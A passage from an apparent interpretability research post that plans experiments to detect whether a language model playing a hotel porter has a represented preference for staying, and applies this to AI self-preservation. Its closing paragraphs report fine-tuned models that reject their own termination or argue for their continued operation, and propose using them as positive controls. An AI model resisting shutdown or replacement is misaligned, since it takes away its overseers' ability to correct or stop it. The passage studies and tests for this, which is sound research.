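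Editing every token may only change the rule that the network follows, so it would help to use scenes with different departure times, such as eleven, one and six o'clock. An edit that only makes the porter more talkative would make him stay longer in general, but an edit taken from a scene where he leaves at one should make him leave around one. This would be the conversational equivalent of changing the vase robot's memory registers.

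Random sampling makes any single run uninformative, as Kaplanski's undisturbed twins showed, so the measure has to be a rate. Detecting a rise from 30% to 45% takes about 160 runs per condition, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. If a second model writes the guest's lines, it should be the same model in every condition. Ko and Geiping found that models talking to Claude Haiku took on traits such as its habit of commenting on the conversation, which could easily affect when a character says goodbye.

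Finally, the experimenter runs the same unedited scenes on a reference model, for example the version before fine-tuning. If the tested model is the reference plus a preference of weight w for the porter's presence, the formula for weighted futures gives

ln( q / (1 − q) ) = ln( p / (1 − p) ) + ln w

where p is the rate of staying in the reference and q is the rate in the tested model. With a weight of 4, rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 become 0.31, 0.63 and 0.90. The shift on this scale is the same in every scene. Sharper sampling would look different. If staying depended on a single token, a temperature of 0.5 would turn the same rates into 0.01, 0.16 and 0.84, which pushes low rates down and high rates up. A model that merely knows more about hotel porters should deviate from the reference in both directions, depending on the scene.

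### What each account predicts

An attractor here means a plain tendency, such as a habit of asking questions that keeps conversations going.

| Measurement | Plain attractor | Forecast | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading along d before anyone mentions leaving | No difference beyond a record of the cue | Differs with the expected departure | Differs with the expected departure |
| Edit along d at one early token | No more effect than a random vector | Changes the reply and the porter's later presence | Changes the reply and the porter's later presence |
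| Rate of staying compared with the reference | Can be higher, even after the experimenter removes d | Equal, if the reference is a good one | Higher by a similar amount in all scenes, and less so without d |
| Porter's end nearly certain | The habit continues until the wording of a farewell interrupts it | Reading for presence falls to almost nothing, and the words prepare a farewell | Reading stays above the reference, and the words favour the few ways of staying |

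Unlike the first two rows, the comparison with the reference distinguishes a forecast from a target, provided that the reference is good and d is also removed. Without the removal, a habit that raises the rate of staying would look like a preference.

The case in the last row works only for strong preferences, though it looks like the most decisive one. Suppose the colleague is already at the door with his coat off, and the porter stays in 1% of the reference model's runs. A weight of 4 on those runs raises this to about 4%. Suppose also that the porter proposes swapping shifts in 60% of the scenes where he ends up staying and 5% of those where he leaves. The forecaster's porter then proposes the swap 5.6% of the time and the weighted porter 7.1%, a difference that takes thousands of runs to detect. With a weight of 100, the porter would stay in half of the runs and propose the swap in a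 third of them. If the porter leaves without trying to stay, this rules out a strong target but not a mild one.

The near-certain case also doesn't settle the problem of the lonely speaker, which returns if the script describes a porter who dreads going home.

### The character or the network

If a preference for staying belongs to the network and not just to the porter, it should also show up with other characters, so the experiment needs to include them.

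Gilg and colleagues offer evidence of how a network represents different characters' preferences. They had models choose between pairs of tasks and trained a probe on the default assistant's activations to predict its preferences. They then applied the probe to the same model playing other characters. For an evil character, whose preferences correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's, the probe's predictions correlated at +0.24 with the character's own preferences. This correlation is weak but positive, so the probe can't just be predicting what the assistant would like. The steering results are stronger. In Gemma-3-27B, adding the probe's direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's moved the choice of the first task from about 5% to about 95%, averaged over six characters.

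These results concern choices between tasks, not staying in a conversation. If they carry over, the network uses partly the same machinery for every character's preferences, and the current speaker determines what those preferences are. A single direction that made every character stay would then show that the characters share machinery, not that the network itself prefers them to stay. Gilg and colleagues also looked for a preference common to all characters and found no clear sign of one.

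The first check swaps the speakers, so that the guest has to leave at eleven and the porter stays. This distinguishes a direction for "the porter remains" from one for "the current speaker remains", because only the second should work when the guest is speaking. Other scenes should have a porter who is tired and wants to go home. If the tested model keeps him at the desk more often than the reference does, and by the same factor as it does for a sociable porter, the weight is unlikely to be part of the portrayal.

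Scenes in which another character gains from the ending are more informative. Suppose the guest is a thief who needs the desk to be empty. If the targets belong to the characters, the porter's lines should contain reasons for staying, and the thief's lines should encourage him to leave, for example by remarking how exhausted he looks. If the network has a general weight on speakers remaining, the thief's lines should also tend to keep the porter there. The experimenter can measure this by letting the tested model write only the porter's lines while the reference writes the thief's, and then reversing the roles. A weight of 4 in the porter's lines and a quarter in the thief's would suggest that the targets belong to the characters, while a weight of 4 in both would suggest that the network has a general weight on speakers remaining.

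A chat model adds a third candidate, the default assistant that plays the porter. When Anthropic's researchers had Sonnet 4.5 play other characters, the Jacobian lens often ranked "disclaimer" and "fictional" highly at the token that opens the assistant's turn, but neither word ranked highly in the base model on the same transcripts. The post-trained model apparently represents the character as different from its usual one, so a tendency to stay could belong to the assistant behind the porter. An experimenter could test this by comparing a chat that closes when the porter leaves with one where the assistant carries on as the colleague. If the porter lingers only in the first, his own presence is probably not the target.

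It is unclear what counts as the assistant's continuation. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, fine-tuned five open models on plain statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, its goal, or the process currently running. The training data expressed no preferences, but models trained to identify with the running process rejected its termination 52 percentage points more often than the models without this fine-tuning, even though a new process with the same weights would take over the work. Models trained to identify with their weights mostly accepted shutdown if an identical copy remained elsewhere (74% approval), but rarely if the replacement was unrelated (18%). The same event can therefore be an ending for one model and not for another, so an experimenter has to specify which kind of continuation a direction is supposed to encode.

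Hao and Ho measured only choices, not activations, but their models could serve as positive controls. The models that identify with the running process come closest to a character that ends with the conversation, and running the same scenes on them and their untrained versions would show whether the test detects a difference. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes another candidate, a model that learned from fine-tuning to argue for its own continued operation. An auditing model talked to it for up to eight turns, and a judge model rated its self-preservation 8 out of 10 in one conversation about moving accounts at a university help desk. This model is a less clean control because it mostly argues from practical losses such as unfinished work, and a helpful assistant might do the same without any preference for continuing. If the test found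 nothing in either kind of model, it could be too insensitive, or the fine-tuning could have put the tendency into the weights without any represented future state.
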